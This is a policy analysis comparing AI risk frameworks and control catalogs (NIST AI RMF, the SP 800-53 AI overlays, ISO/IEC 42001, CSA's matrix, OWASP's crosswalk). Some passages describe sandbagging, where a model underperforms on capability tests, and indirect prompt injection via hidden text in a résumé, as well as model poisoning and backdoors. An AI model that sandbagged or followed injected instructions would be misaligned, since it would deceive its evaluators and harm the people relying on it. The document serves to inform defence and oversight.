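The closest thing to a set of tests is AI Verify, a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. NIST (2025) describes its aim as helping companies be more transparent through standardised tests and stronger internal processes. A crosswalk from NIST (2023) links GOVERN 1 alone to 17 numbered items under nine headings, from transparency and safety to data governance. These links bring a reader closer to something checkable, but linking a broad category to 17 items doesn't show which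 of them matter most, or whether all 17 together would achieve the outcome.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, compared several AI frameworks and found a "meaningful gap" in work comparing their technical controls. It classes the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify as operational frameworks, separate from broader statements of principle. The AI RMF is more practical than a declaration about trustworthy AI, but it is still a set of outcomes rather than a catalog of controls like SP 800-53.

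NIST keeps these crosswalks on its AI website, separately from the OLIR catalog. A contributor emails a short description and a link. NIST staff then check that the other document is free to use, that the crosswalk reflects the AI RMF accurately, and that it isn't an advertisement. A listing doesn't imply that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. The process has no equivalent of OLIR's 30-day comment period or its standard template.

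It is unclear whether the AI RMF is also a focal document in OLIR. NIST's *Informative Reference Catalog*, the catalog's introductory page, names the CSF as the catalog's application and doesn't list the focal documents. The page advises federal civilian agencies to start with NIST's own mappings. An agency that started with NIST's three AI crosswalks would find that none of them leads to a list of federal controls.

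### Berkeley's more detailed profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to supply some of the missing detail. Their profile follows the AI RMF's subcategories but is mainly for developers of general-purpose models, such as the company that rents its model to the clinics. The first edition came out in 2023. An update in January 2025 added actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile and resources on testing models' capabilities and protecting models from theft.

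One addition concerns *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. The researchers discuss it under GOVERN 2.1 and MAP 5.1 as a risk when evaluating hazardous capabilities. A developer that accounts for this risk won't treat one failed attempt to write attack software as proof that its model can't do it. Neither NIST document includes this warning in its material on MEASURE 2.6.

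The Berkeley profile is more useful to a developer than NIST's because it has a narrower audience. The measurement problem remains, since a developer that knows about sandbagging still needs a reliable way to detect it. Berkeley also lacks NIST's authority. A regulator or customer could ask a developer to follow the profile, but no government-wide rule makes it the default the way FIPS 200 does for SP 800-53.

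### The case for leaving the framework open

NIST had good reasons not to write the AI RMF as a list of requirements. The framework is for organisations of every size and sector. MEASURE 2.6 covers a dental chatbot, a self-driving lorry and a program that sorts job applications, and a safety test for one would be useless for the others. NIST also wanted the framework to allow for risks nobody had foreseen.

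A premature catalog could also do harm by locking in bad practice. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, objected that some of the proposed actions relied on immature technology, such as identifiers for AI-generated content, and that nobody could carry them out immediately. It recommended sorting the actions by the maturity of the technology they need. NIST's final profile has no such ranking and still includes several actions on identifying AI-generated content. If those actions had been mandatory, companies would have had to buy tools that didn't yet work well.

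The AI RMF leaves so much open that an organisation's claim to follow it reveals very little about what the organisation does. For example, two dental chains could use the same chatbot. One has a manager try it for an afternoon, sets its tolerance at "no serious complaints", and reviews the complaints each year. The other has dentists write 3,000 test questions, monitors live conversations and switches the chatbot off after any dangerous answer. Both evaluate the chatbot regularly, compare the results with a tolerance and keep records. Each could claim in good faith to be working towards MEASURE 2.6, although their practices have almost nothing in common. NIST also lets organisations choose which subcategories to apply, so a third chain could skip MEASURE 2.6 and still call itself a user of the framework.

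This complaint partly applies to cybersecurity too, since two holders of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can have different controls. But a customer can ask either holder about a numbered control such as AC-6(7), and the AI RMF has no equivalent for the customer to ask about the chatbot.

The variety of AI uses does not rule out a control catalog. SP 800-53 also serves very different systems, partly because its controls have blanks for organizations to fill in. A control for AI could read: "Test the system with [number] cases written by [qualified people] before release and after [defined changes]." The clinics and the lorry company would fill it in differently, but an assessor could check either version.

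Rapid change is a better argument, though vague documents go out of date as well. The Generative AI Profile's passage on chemical and biological weapons relies on studies that found models gave minimal help beyond a search engine. NIST limited this finding to the leading models at the time of those studies. Developers have since released several generations of far more capable models, but the passage has not changed since July 2024. The Playbook's next update is pending a revision of the AI RMF. By contrast, NIST took only weeks to update SP 800-53 in 2025.

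NIST itself gives the strongest reason for caution, which is that people don't agree on how to measure AI risks. A control with a blank for the number of test cases is useful only if people broadly agree on what the test should measure. NIST could write controls now where that agreement exists, as with checking that a chatbot hands over to a human when it should, but elsewhere a numbered control would make the lack of agreement harder to see.

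### Colorado's attempt to use the AI RMF in law

Colorado's original AI act would have given these differences legal consequences. It required reasonable care from deployers of AI systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), deployers could demonstrate this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF. LawFuel mentions ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative.

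Suppose the clinics used AI to rank applicants for receptionist jobs, and a rejected applicant complained. The chain would hand over its policies, its list of AI systems and its risk committee's minutes. The state's lawyers might point out that the chain had never tested whether the ranking disadvantaged older applicants. The chain could reply that NIST lets users select from the subcategories and set their own risk tolerance. A judge would have no baseline for deciding whether the programme was good enough, and no assessment procedure for an expert witness to follow.

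Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI act on 14 May 2026, before the original duties took effect, so no judge had to apply them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the required risk management programme and the act's affirmative defences, which are arguments that can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. The law firm calls the deleted standards vague. That fits the weakness of the AI RMF as a legal test, but doesn't show that legislators repealed the act because of it. They also removed annual impact assessments and left discrimination to existing law, which suggests they wanted to reduce the burden on companies more broadly.

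The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) summarises the new law's requirements as transparency, documentation and rights for consumers when automated tools materially influence a decision. An investigator can check fairly easily whether the clinics told an applicant that software had helped to rank her. That check wouldn't show whether the ranking was fair, since the clinics could fully comply with the notice requirement even if the ranking was badly biased.

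## NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems

NIST has begun to write AI controls that an assessor could test, but only for security. In the webinar *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, NIST staff members Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) said that existing guidelines on AI security were "often very high-level" and that organisations needed ones they could assess consistently.

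NIST chose to adapt SP 800-53 through overlays instead of starting a new catalog. It expects AI systems to need largely the same security controls as other software. Many organisations already use those controls, and assessors can reuse the procedures in SP 800-53A. Agencies had to wait for test procedures when SP 800-53 was first published, and reusing the existing ones could spare them another such wait.

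### Five uses of AI and a slipping timetable

NIST set out its plan in a concept paper on 14 August 2025. The announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, says the idea came from feedback at an earlier workshop on AI and cybersecurity. NIST proposed overlays for five use cases, which it later grouped into four volumes that follow an introductory volume on method.

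| Use case | What it covers | Example | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Systems that estimate future outcomes from past data | Reviewing job applications | A |
| Generative AI | Systems that create text, images and other content | Summarising documents for staff | B |
| AI developers | Organisations that build models | Protecting a model's files during development | C |
| Single agent | One system that plans and acts with limited supervision | An office assistant that creates calendar entries | D |
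| Multiple agents | Several agents that coordinate their actions | One agent that orders dental supplies while another checks the budget | D |

The clinics' night-time chatbot uses generative AI, but it may fall outside volume B because it talks to patients. Pillitteri and Vassilev's 2025 examples for that use case covered AI that an organisation's own staff use for internal work.

NIST aimed to publish a draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) instead released an annotated outline of the volume on predictive AI and set a new target of April to June for the full draft. It planned to release the remaining volumes in 2026 and 2027, "pending available resources".

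NIST has missed the second target as well. On 2 December 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed the concept paper and the outline but no draft or finished overlay. On 20 October, under the presidential order on "Super Intelligence", the project had changed its name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The new name leaves out "securing", which is the project's purpose.

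In 2025, NIST updated the main catalog within weeks, but it added only three items, on subjects that software engineers already understood. The overlays need more groundwork. Even so, the planned order is awkward for organisations that already use agents, because NIST plans to cover agents in the last volume.

### What is in the January outline

The outline covers two business uses of predictive AI. In one, a company analyses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail, and orders maintenance automatically. In the other, a company scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. For each use, the outline covers models that run on the company's own computers and models that a cloud provider hosts.

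NIST chooses controls by starting from a numbered list of known attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its guide to attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn and respond. NIST matches each attack with SP 800-53 controls that could prevent or limit it. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have and tailors them to the use case.

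One such attack is *model poisoning*, in which someone corrupts a model to make it behave wrongly or to hide a way in for later. Pillitteri and Vassilev list 11 controls that might help, including least privilege, protection of stored data, monitoring, and checks for unauthorised changes to files. An organisation then looks for gaps in its existing controls. The clinics might find that they scan every server for malicious software but have never checked whether anyone has altered the file containing their hiring model.

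The outline has sample entries for 11 controls and enhancements. Five are in SP 800-53's moderate baseline and six would be additions. NIST lists 48 more as candidates, as varied as automatic voltage controls and consent to the use of personal data. It also asks reviewers whether AI needs any controls that SP 800-53 doesn't contain.

The samples change very little of the catalog's binding text. All 11 have new discussion, one has a suggested parameter, and none has a reworded requirement. The parameter is in RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning, and sets how often an organisation scans. NIST suggests scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation defines. The first two are useful because a changed model can have new weaknesses, but the third leaves the frequency unspecified, as the original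 control does.

SA-15(01), on quality metrics for developers, has the same problem. In its new discussion, NIST says that organisations aren't expected to deploy a model until it meets their metrics, which can include how well it resists known attacks. But each organisation defines its own metrics, so a careless company could set them low enough for any model to pass. MEASURE 2.6 in the AI RMF also allows this, since organisations choose their own risk tolerance.

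NIST also assumes that an organisation using the overlay already has the whole moderate baseline and a working security programme in place. This keeps the overlay short, but a small dental practice can't use it as a starting point. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

### Least privilege for a hiring model

AC-6 (AC-06 in the outline) limits people and running programs to the access their tasks need, so the base control applies to AI systems unchanged. The overlay explains what the control means for those systems.

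Suppose the forty clinics use a predictive model to rank applicants for receptionist jobs. A *training pipeline*, a series of programs that prepares data and trains the model, updates it after each round of hiring. An *inference service* uses the trained model to score each new application. A monitoring program checks the scores for anything unusual. All three have accounts on the clinics' system, as the recruiter does.

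NIST explicitly extends least privilege to services, models, pipelines and AI agents in its new discussion. It suggests that organisations consider giving the training pipeline, the inference service and the monitoring program separate identities instead of a shared account. Service accounts would have access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects the right permissions to change over the system's life. An engineer who needs to read thousands of old applications while building the model may not need any of them once the model is running.

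An assessor could examine the permissions, interview the engineer who runs the pipeline, and test what each account can do. The last column here has examples of what she might look for:

| Account | Access it needs | Access it shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Past applications and hiring results; permission to save a new version of the model | Patients' treatment notes |
| Inference service | New applications and the current model | Permission to replace the model |
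| Monitoring program | Scores and activity logs | Permission to delete the logs |
| Recruiter | Applications and rankings | Permission to change the training data |

Suppose the assessor finds that the training pipeline and the inference service share an account. The inference service opens files from strangers, so an applicant who hid malicious code in a résumé might take control of the service, and could then use the shared account to replace the model with one that favours the applicant's friends. The assessor would probably mark AC-06 "other than satisfied", because the inference service can change a model that it only needs to run.

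She could have reached this finding without the overlay, since it rests on AC-6, which already covers programs as well as people. But an assessor who mostly checks payroll systems might not know that training and inference are separate jobs, and the overlay would show her where to look. NIST asks organisations only to "consider" separate identities, so one that considered them and kept a shared account hasn't failed the control for that reason alone.

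The outline also has no assessment steps of its own. Assessors can reuse SP 800-53A for AC-06, because account permissions work the same way for a model file as for a spreadsheet. They will need more help with SC-07(10), on preventing *exfiltration*, the unauthorised removal of information. Here NIST wants organisations to stop outsiders from learning about the model or its training data just by using the system. It suggests testing whether an attacker can feed the model information that makes it reveal more, but doesn't specify how many attempts to make or how much leakage is acceptable.

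### The Cyber AI Profile

The overlays apply SP 800-53 to AI, and a companion document applies the CSF to AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8596), or the Cyber AI Profile, arranges its guidance under the CSF's functions, categories and subcategories. NIST released it as a preliminary draft in December 2025.

The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a power grid that uses AI to balance loads. "Defend" covers using AI to detect and respond to attacks. "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI, for example to write fake emails that fool a particular receptionist, so it is relevant even to a dental practice that uses no AI.

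An organisation could use the profile and an overlay together by picking an outcome from the CSF, reading in the profile how AI affects it, and taking controls from the overlay. This gives AI security the same separation of outcomes from controls that the CSF and SP 800-53 already provide, which the AI RMF doesn't have for safety or fairness.

More than 6,500 people joined the online community that NIST consulted, and security professionals' first reactions to the draft were mixed, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told the site that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. That is a serious gap for anyone running teams of agents, and NIST has also left multi-agent systems to the last volume of its overlays.

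Comments on the profile closed on 30 January 2026. In April, NIST (2026) circulated proposed changes to its elements and contents before the first of three online working sessions, on 28 April. The two May sessions covered extending the technical content and making the profile easier to use. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". ExecutiveGov had reported that NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. NIST would have to consult on that draft before finishing the profile, so a final version is very unlikely before 2027.

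In their October 2026 guidance on AI incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA likewise tagged many of the practices with CSF outcomes.

### Attacks without a complete defence

In AI, as in the rest of cybersecurity, an organisation can implement every relevant control and still be successfully attacked. AI also adds attacks for which engineers have only partial defences. When NIST announced an earlier edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, it warned that developers had "no foolproof defense" against attempts to confuse or poison their systems. It gave the example of a driverless car that stray road markings could send into oncoming traffic, which could happen without anyone breaking into the car's computer.

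On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and includes a new index of them. NIST describes, in general terms, current challenges throughout the life of an AI system and methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks. Only attacks that at least partly succeed have consequences to manage, so NIST evidently doesn't expect the known mitigations to stop every attack.

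In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it presents as further support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The January outline includes CA-7, SP 800-53's control on continuous monitoring, among its candidates.

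An analogy in the January outline shows why old methods may not carry over. Under SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking the data that enters a predictive system for hidden commands, much as engineers look for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part of a request is a command and which is only data.

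A large language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's document as text, with no equally firm boundary between them. If the clinics replaced their predictive hiring model with a language model, an applicant could write "Rank this candidate first" in white letters on a white page. The recruiter wouldn't see the sentence, but the model might follow it. Security engineers call this *indirect prompt injection*, and Pillitteri and Vassilev include it among the risks particular to generative AI.

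In a January 2026 request for information, NIST noted that organisations were trying to protect agents with both familiar methods, such as least privilege, and new ones, such as an *instruction hierarchy* (Federal Register, 2026). An instruction hierarchy sets whose instructions a model should prioritise when they conflict.

An instruction hierarchy works only if the model follows it, and a model that resists 1,000 hidden instructions in testing may follow the next one. Least privilege limits the damage even when the model follows a malicious instruction. If the agent's account can't open the payroll file, an instruction hidden in a résumé can't make the agent copy it unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the access system. An assessor can test that permission in a minute. This is a strong argument for extending SP 800-53 to AI before researchers have solved prompt injection.

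But permissions don't protect the tasks an agent has to perform. The hiring model must be able to rank applicants, so AC-06 can't stop a hidden sentence from changing the ranking.

### Where security ends and safety begins

NIST's project page says that the overlays focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "information and users". It lists *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns during training and that largely determine how it responds, among the components covered. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for it, and can often remove its safeguards with further training.

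The weights of the clinics' rented chatbot are on its developer's servers, so the volume for developers would be the relevant one. Here are four things that could go wrong:

| Event | What security has failed to protect | Do the overlays cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Confidentiality | Yes |
| An intruder alters the weights so that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses | Integrity | Yes |
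| A criminal encrypts the weights and demands a ransom | Availability | Yes |
| The unaltered chatbot tells a patient who is struggling to swallow to wait until morning | Nothing | No |

A patient can't tell whether bad advice comes from a sabotaged model or from one that was never good enough, but the developer's engineers can check by comparing the model's weights with an approved copy. They could do this under SI-07, the control on software and information integrity, which is on the outline's candidate list. If an intruder has altered the file, the two won't match. In the case of the patient who can't swallow, they match exactly. The patient was also allowed to use the chatbot, the logs are complete, and the servers ran all night, so an assessor could mark every security control "satisfied" while the chatbot remained dangerous.

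Some controls do address a model's behaviour, to a limited extent. CM-04 requires an organisation to analyse the likely effects of a change before making it. In the outline, NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could make a predictive model biased or less accurate, and extends the analysis to the model's behaviour. If the clinics planned an update that would make their hiring model mark down older applicants, the analysis might reveal this before the update was made. But CM-04 applies only when something changes, so a model that had marked down older applicants from its first day could go on doing so. The control also doesn't specify how much bias is too much.

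NIST's candidate list also includes SI-15, on filtering a system's output, and SI-17, on fail-safe procedures. Both could apply to a chatbot that should hand an emergency over to a dentist. NIST hasn't published any AI-specific text for either, and the list is for predictive systems, so it is too early to say how much they will cover.

Deliberate misuse is harder to place, because a paying customer who asks a model to help design a weapon hasn't stolen or altered anything, yet the developer must still defend against them. NIST may deal with this in the volume for developers. *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes, "resources pending", to link SP 800-53's controls to Draft AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, and to its practices for developing them securely. If NIST completes those links, developers will be able to see which security controls also help against misuse.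 Restricting who may use a risky model is probably one of them. The links wouldn't cover which requests the model should refuse.

NIST's November 2026 report on managing AI incidents similarly distinguishes cybersecurity attacks on AI systems from harm that arises through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, but it covers both. That makes practical sense for the clinics, because the same manager may have to switch off the chatbot in the middle of the night and work out which patients to call, whether an intruder has altered it or it has simply given bad advice. Preventing the two takes different work. SP 800-53 already has many controls against intruders, and the overlays should make them easier to apply to AI. The clinics still have to write their own test of whether the unaltered chatbot recognises an emergency.

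## ISO/IEC 42001 and the private AI control lists

Before the clinics write their own controls for the chatbot, they should check whether someone else already has. Several organisations publish numbered lists of AI controls, so AI does have catalogs of a kind. One list comes with a certificate, and another has 247 entries. But most of them cover security and record-keeping more fully than how an AI system behaves.

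### Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies the design of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI, with a management system, a list of controls in Annex A and a Statement of Applicability. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) lists the controls by title and links them to Singapore's testing framework.

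| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review of the AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Reporting of concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the data a system uses |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Impact assessment process |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Verification and validation |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Data quality |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Communication of incidents |
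| A.9 Use | 3 | Intended use of the system |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities |

The annex takes up four pages, and Annex B adds 25 pages of guidance that organisations must consider when they implement the controls. ISO (2023) defines a control as any "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", so a written policy counts as one.

The impact assessment controls come closest to covering the chatbot's possible effects on patients. Under A.5.2, the chain needs a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. Under clause 6.1.4 of the standard, the assessment covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The other three controls in the group cover record-keeping, effects on people and effects on society.

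Consultants have filled in some of the detail. Thamer James' *ISO 42001 Impacts of AI Systems* (2025) describes a procedure for deciding when an assessment is needed and who does it. The assessors identify what could go wrong, analyse the consequences, compare them with acceptance criteria and plan a response. James' *ISO 42001 Documentation of AI Impact Assessments* (2025) adds that the record should include possible misuse, points of failure and the role of human oversight.

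For the chatbot, the chain might record that a patient with a dangerous swelling could receive false reassurance and die, that it considers this risk unacceptable, and that the chatbot must therefore pass any mention of swelling to the on-call dentist. An auditor could check who approved the assessment and whether the on-call dentist's phone works. But the chain sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, just as it sets its own risk tolerance under the AI RMF.

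### What a certifier checks

In July 2025, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the certifiers. The British Standards Institution hoped the rules would prevent a "wild west" of unchecked vendors, Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

ISO (2025) requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including a year related to AI systems. The audit team must collectively know every control in Annex A. A certifier can't advise its clients on managing AI, or carry out their internal audits under another name. For a transition period of up to two years after 2025, auditors can qualify as team leaders if they have experience of three ISO/IEC 27001 audits instead of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, presumably because few people had audited an AI management system when the rules came out.

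Suppose the chain applies for a certificate. The auditor reads its AI policy, its Statement of Applicability and the chatbot's impact assessment, and interviews the manager responsible. She also asks for test records, because A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation. If the chain planned to test the chatbot on 50 emergencies after every model change and skipped the tests in June, she has a clear finding. If it planned only five, she can question whether five is enough, but the standard sets no minimum. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't set one either. Its annexes cover audit length and certificate layout, and it has no steps for testing each control.

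A client may want to withhold source code or raw data as confidential. The certifier can then go ahead only if it decides it can audit the system adequately without them.

A certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. It must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and state that it doesn't authorise the holder to label products. The chain could therefore advertise its certified management system, but couldn't put a certification mark on the chatbot. ISO (2025) notes on its web page for ISO/IEC 42006 that certifiers can build the standard into separate schemes for AI products. Such a scheme would still need its own product tests.

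### Process and behaviour

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar make this limit their main criticism in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (July 2026). They work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and argue that ISO/IEC 42001 governs whether an organisation has an impact assessment procedure, "not what a model does when tested". They make the same criticism of the AI RMF.

Their example is the leaking of personal data. They link the risk to seven outside documents, which they describe as requiring organisations to control it. That is generous, since several of the seven only name or classify risks. They then take published test results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. The testers put email addresses into the model's input and measured how often it revealed them:

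| Examples of disclosure shown to the model first | Addresses revealed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One | 51% |
| Three | 84% |

A casual tester would have found the model safe. The average of the three results, 45%, would also have hidden how quickly the model stopped refusing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade a system on its worst result, which gives this one an E, the lowest grade. A company could have been using this model even if its impact assessment was flawless.

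The example shows that checking a process is different from checking a behaviour, but it doesn't settle how to grade the behaviour. The model is long out of date, and the figures come from a public benchmark, not an audit of a system in use. The top severity band for this kind of leak starts at 60%, a threshold the researchers call a first attempt. Eticas keeps its thresholds for the other tested risks private, so a rival auditor can't reproduce those grades. Eticas also sells the kind of audit the paper recommends.

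Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly tell anyone who expects a management standard to measure a model that ISO/IEC 27001 works in much the same way, and companies still find its certificate useful when they choose suppliers. But although ISO/IEC 27001 is about as vague, security auditors have decades of shared practice to fill the gaps. An auditor who reads its one-line control on backups knows what a working backup looks like and can ask to see a file restored. Auditors have no equally settled idea of what a safe chatbot looks like to help them apply ISO/IEC 42001's "verification and validation".

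Process controls also matter more than the criticism suggests, by Eticas's own account. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that failures in real incidents come mainly from poor governance, because nobody had required a fairness check before launch. A rule requiring a test is worth having even when people disagree about what counts as passing.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, has written a much longer list, the AI Controls Matrix. The first version, released in July 2025, had 243 controls (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Version 1.1 has 247 controls in 18 domains and a questionnaire of 320 questions (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework*, June 2026).

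The matrix extends CSA's existing list for cloud computing, so much of it covers familiar subjects such as data centres, encryption keys and business continuity. One domain, Model Security, is new (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It has 13 controls, on matters such as poisoned models and the protection of model weights.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) sorts the controls by who should carry them out, which is useful because an AI service usually involves several companies. The clinics are an "AI customer", while the company that built the chatbot's model is a "model provider". CSA also gives each role its own implementation guidance. *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) adds structured steps for auditors, which ISO/IEC 42006 lacks. A company can publish a self-assessment in CSA's registry or pay for an outside audit.

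The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* includes a control that requires an independent assessment at least once a year "according to relevant standards". An auditor can easily check the date of the last assessment, but its quality depends on which standards the company considered relevant. The guidance recommends using assessors who know AI and, where applicable, testing the system by trying to attack it.

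CSA has also compared the matrix with other documents. The figures show how many of its 247 controls have a counterpart in each:

| Document | Full counterpart | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, the German government's criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
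| AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Bregkou says the gap in the last row is intentional, because NIST wrote risk frameworks and left infrastructure security to documents such as SP 800-53. The matrix therefore fills part of the space beneath the AI RMF with controls that federal agencies already had. The comparison shows how much of the matrix the AI RMF covers, but not how many of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories an organisation would achieve by adopting the matrix, so the clinics can't use it to tell whether they would meet MEASURE 2.6.

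### Prompt injection in the OWASP crosswalk

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of common weaknesses in web applications, starts from vulnerabilities. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, links 51 of them to controls in 25 frameworks. Guilherme Junior, the project's leader, describes an earlier version with 41 vulnerabilities in more detail in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*.

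Prompt injection, the hidden instruction in a résumé or a patient's message, is LLM01 in OWASP's 2025 list for language models. Someone who looks it up in the earlier version can follow links to very different kinds of document:

| Linked document | What it contains | What the clinics might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI | Learn how the attack works |
| AI RMF | Outcomes | Assign someone to assess the risk |
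| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management controls | Record the risk and the planned response |
| CIS Controls | Security safeguards in three groups | Restrict what the chatbot's account can open |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Test cases with pass criteria | Try the attack and see whether it works |

The five links lead to different kinds of material. ATLAS contains no requirements because it is a list of attacks. Restricting the account limits the damage from a successful injection, but only the test cases would show whether the chatbot is vulnerable to one. All five links can reasonably be called relevant to prompt injection, but an organisation can't substitute one for another.

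The crosswalk makes that mistake easy. Guilherme Junior's web app offers to score an organisation's coverage in 60 seconds, based on the frameworks the organisation has adopted. Users can also upload test results to validate the score. A clinic that skipped this step might see prompt injection marked as covered even though nobody had tried it on the chatbot.

Lists outside the crosswalk differ too. RAND, a research organisation, links prompt injection to a control on continuously monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs. The AI Controls Matrix has a control called prompt differentiation (AIS-15), which, judging by its title, is about separating one kind of prompt from another. Monitoring might catch an attack that separation failed to stop, so a careful developer would want both.

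OWASP's project does include something the other lists mostly lack, which is ready-made tests with thresholds. In one set, the threshold is 5% for a type of injection attack, presumably the largest share of attempts that may succeed. That gives an auditor a number, though not necessarily a safe one. If each attempt is independent and has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times gets through at least once with probability

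1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

### Many lists, and the links between them

Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 classifications of AI risk, and complain that customers can't compare one audit with another. The number of control lists is growing too. *ISO 42001*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links the standard's controls to practical measures such as locking a model's version so that a supplier's update can't change it unnoticed. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* starts from SP 800-53, as NIST's overlays do.

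This variety has some benefits while nobody knows which controls work best. A bank and a dental chain need different advice, and private groups can publish it faster than an international committee. Cybersecurity has several catalogs too. But a supplier to five large customers may have to answer five questionnaires about the same chatbot, and a supplier with weak controls can choose the list that makes it look best.

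Crosswalks are meant to reduce this work, but some are poor. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AICM v1 Coverage Analysis* links AIS-15, which covers separating prompts, to SP 800-53's controls on software development. The gaps it describes in those controls concern fairness testing and human oversight, which have little to do with separating prompts and may belong to another control. The same organization's *ISO 42001:2023 Control Mappings* matches SP 800-53's control on fixing software flaws to ISO/IEC 42001's control on operating and monitoring an AI system, although a clinic could install every update on time without ever reading what its chatbot tells patients.

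HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, warns in *What about ISO 42001* that its AI requirements support the ISO/IEC 42001 items they link to but may not fully cover them. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges a related problem in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. A language model can map the whole matrix in minutes, but there is no authoritative crosswalk to NIST's documents to check the result against.

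Dhiman argues that even accurate tables of matching controls can mislead, because the documents govern different things. The EU AI Act applies to particular systems and the companies that supply or use them, ISO/IEC 42001 to how an organisation is managed, and the AI RMF to how it handles risk. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore follow every match between the standard and the Act and still sell a system that breaks the law.

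### What the lists still lack

The lists do supply much of what a catalog adds to an outcome, though unevenly:

| List | Specific action | Way to select | Way to test | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Yes | Baselines by potential harm | Written procedure for each control | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | Mostly processes and records | Organisation's own risk assessment | Audit of the management system | Yes |
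| AI Controls Matrix | Yes, mainly for security | By role and type of system | Auditing steps and a questionnaire | Yes |
| OWASP crosswalk | In the linked documents | By vulnerability | Ready-made tests for some attacks | Yes, but numbers change |

OWASP renumbers its list from 01 in each edition. RAND's control list uses LLM06 for the disclosure of sensitive information, as OWASP did in its first edition. In the 2025 edition, LLM06 means giving an AI system too much freedom to act. A contract that cites the number without the year could refer to the wrong risk, a problem that NIST's numbering avoids.

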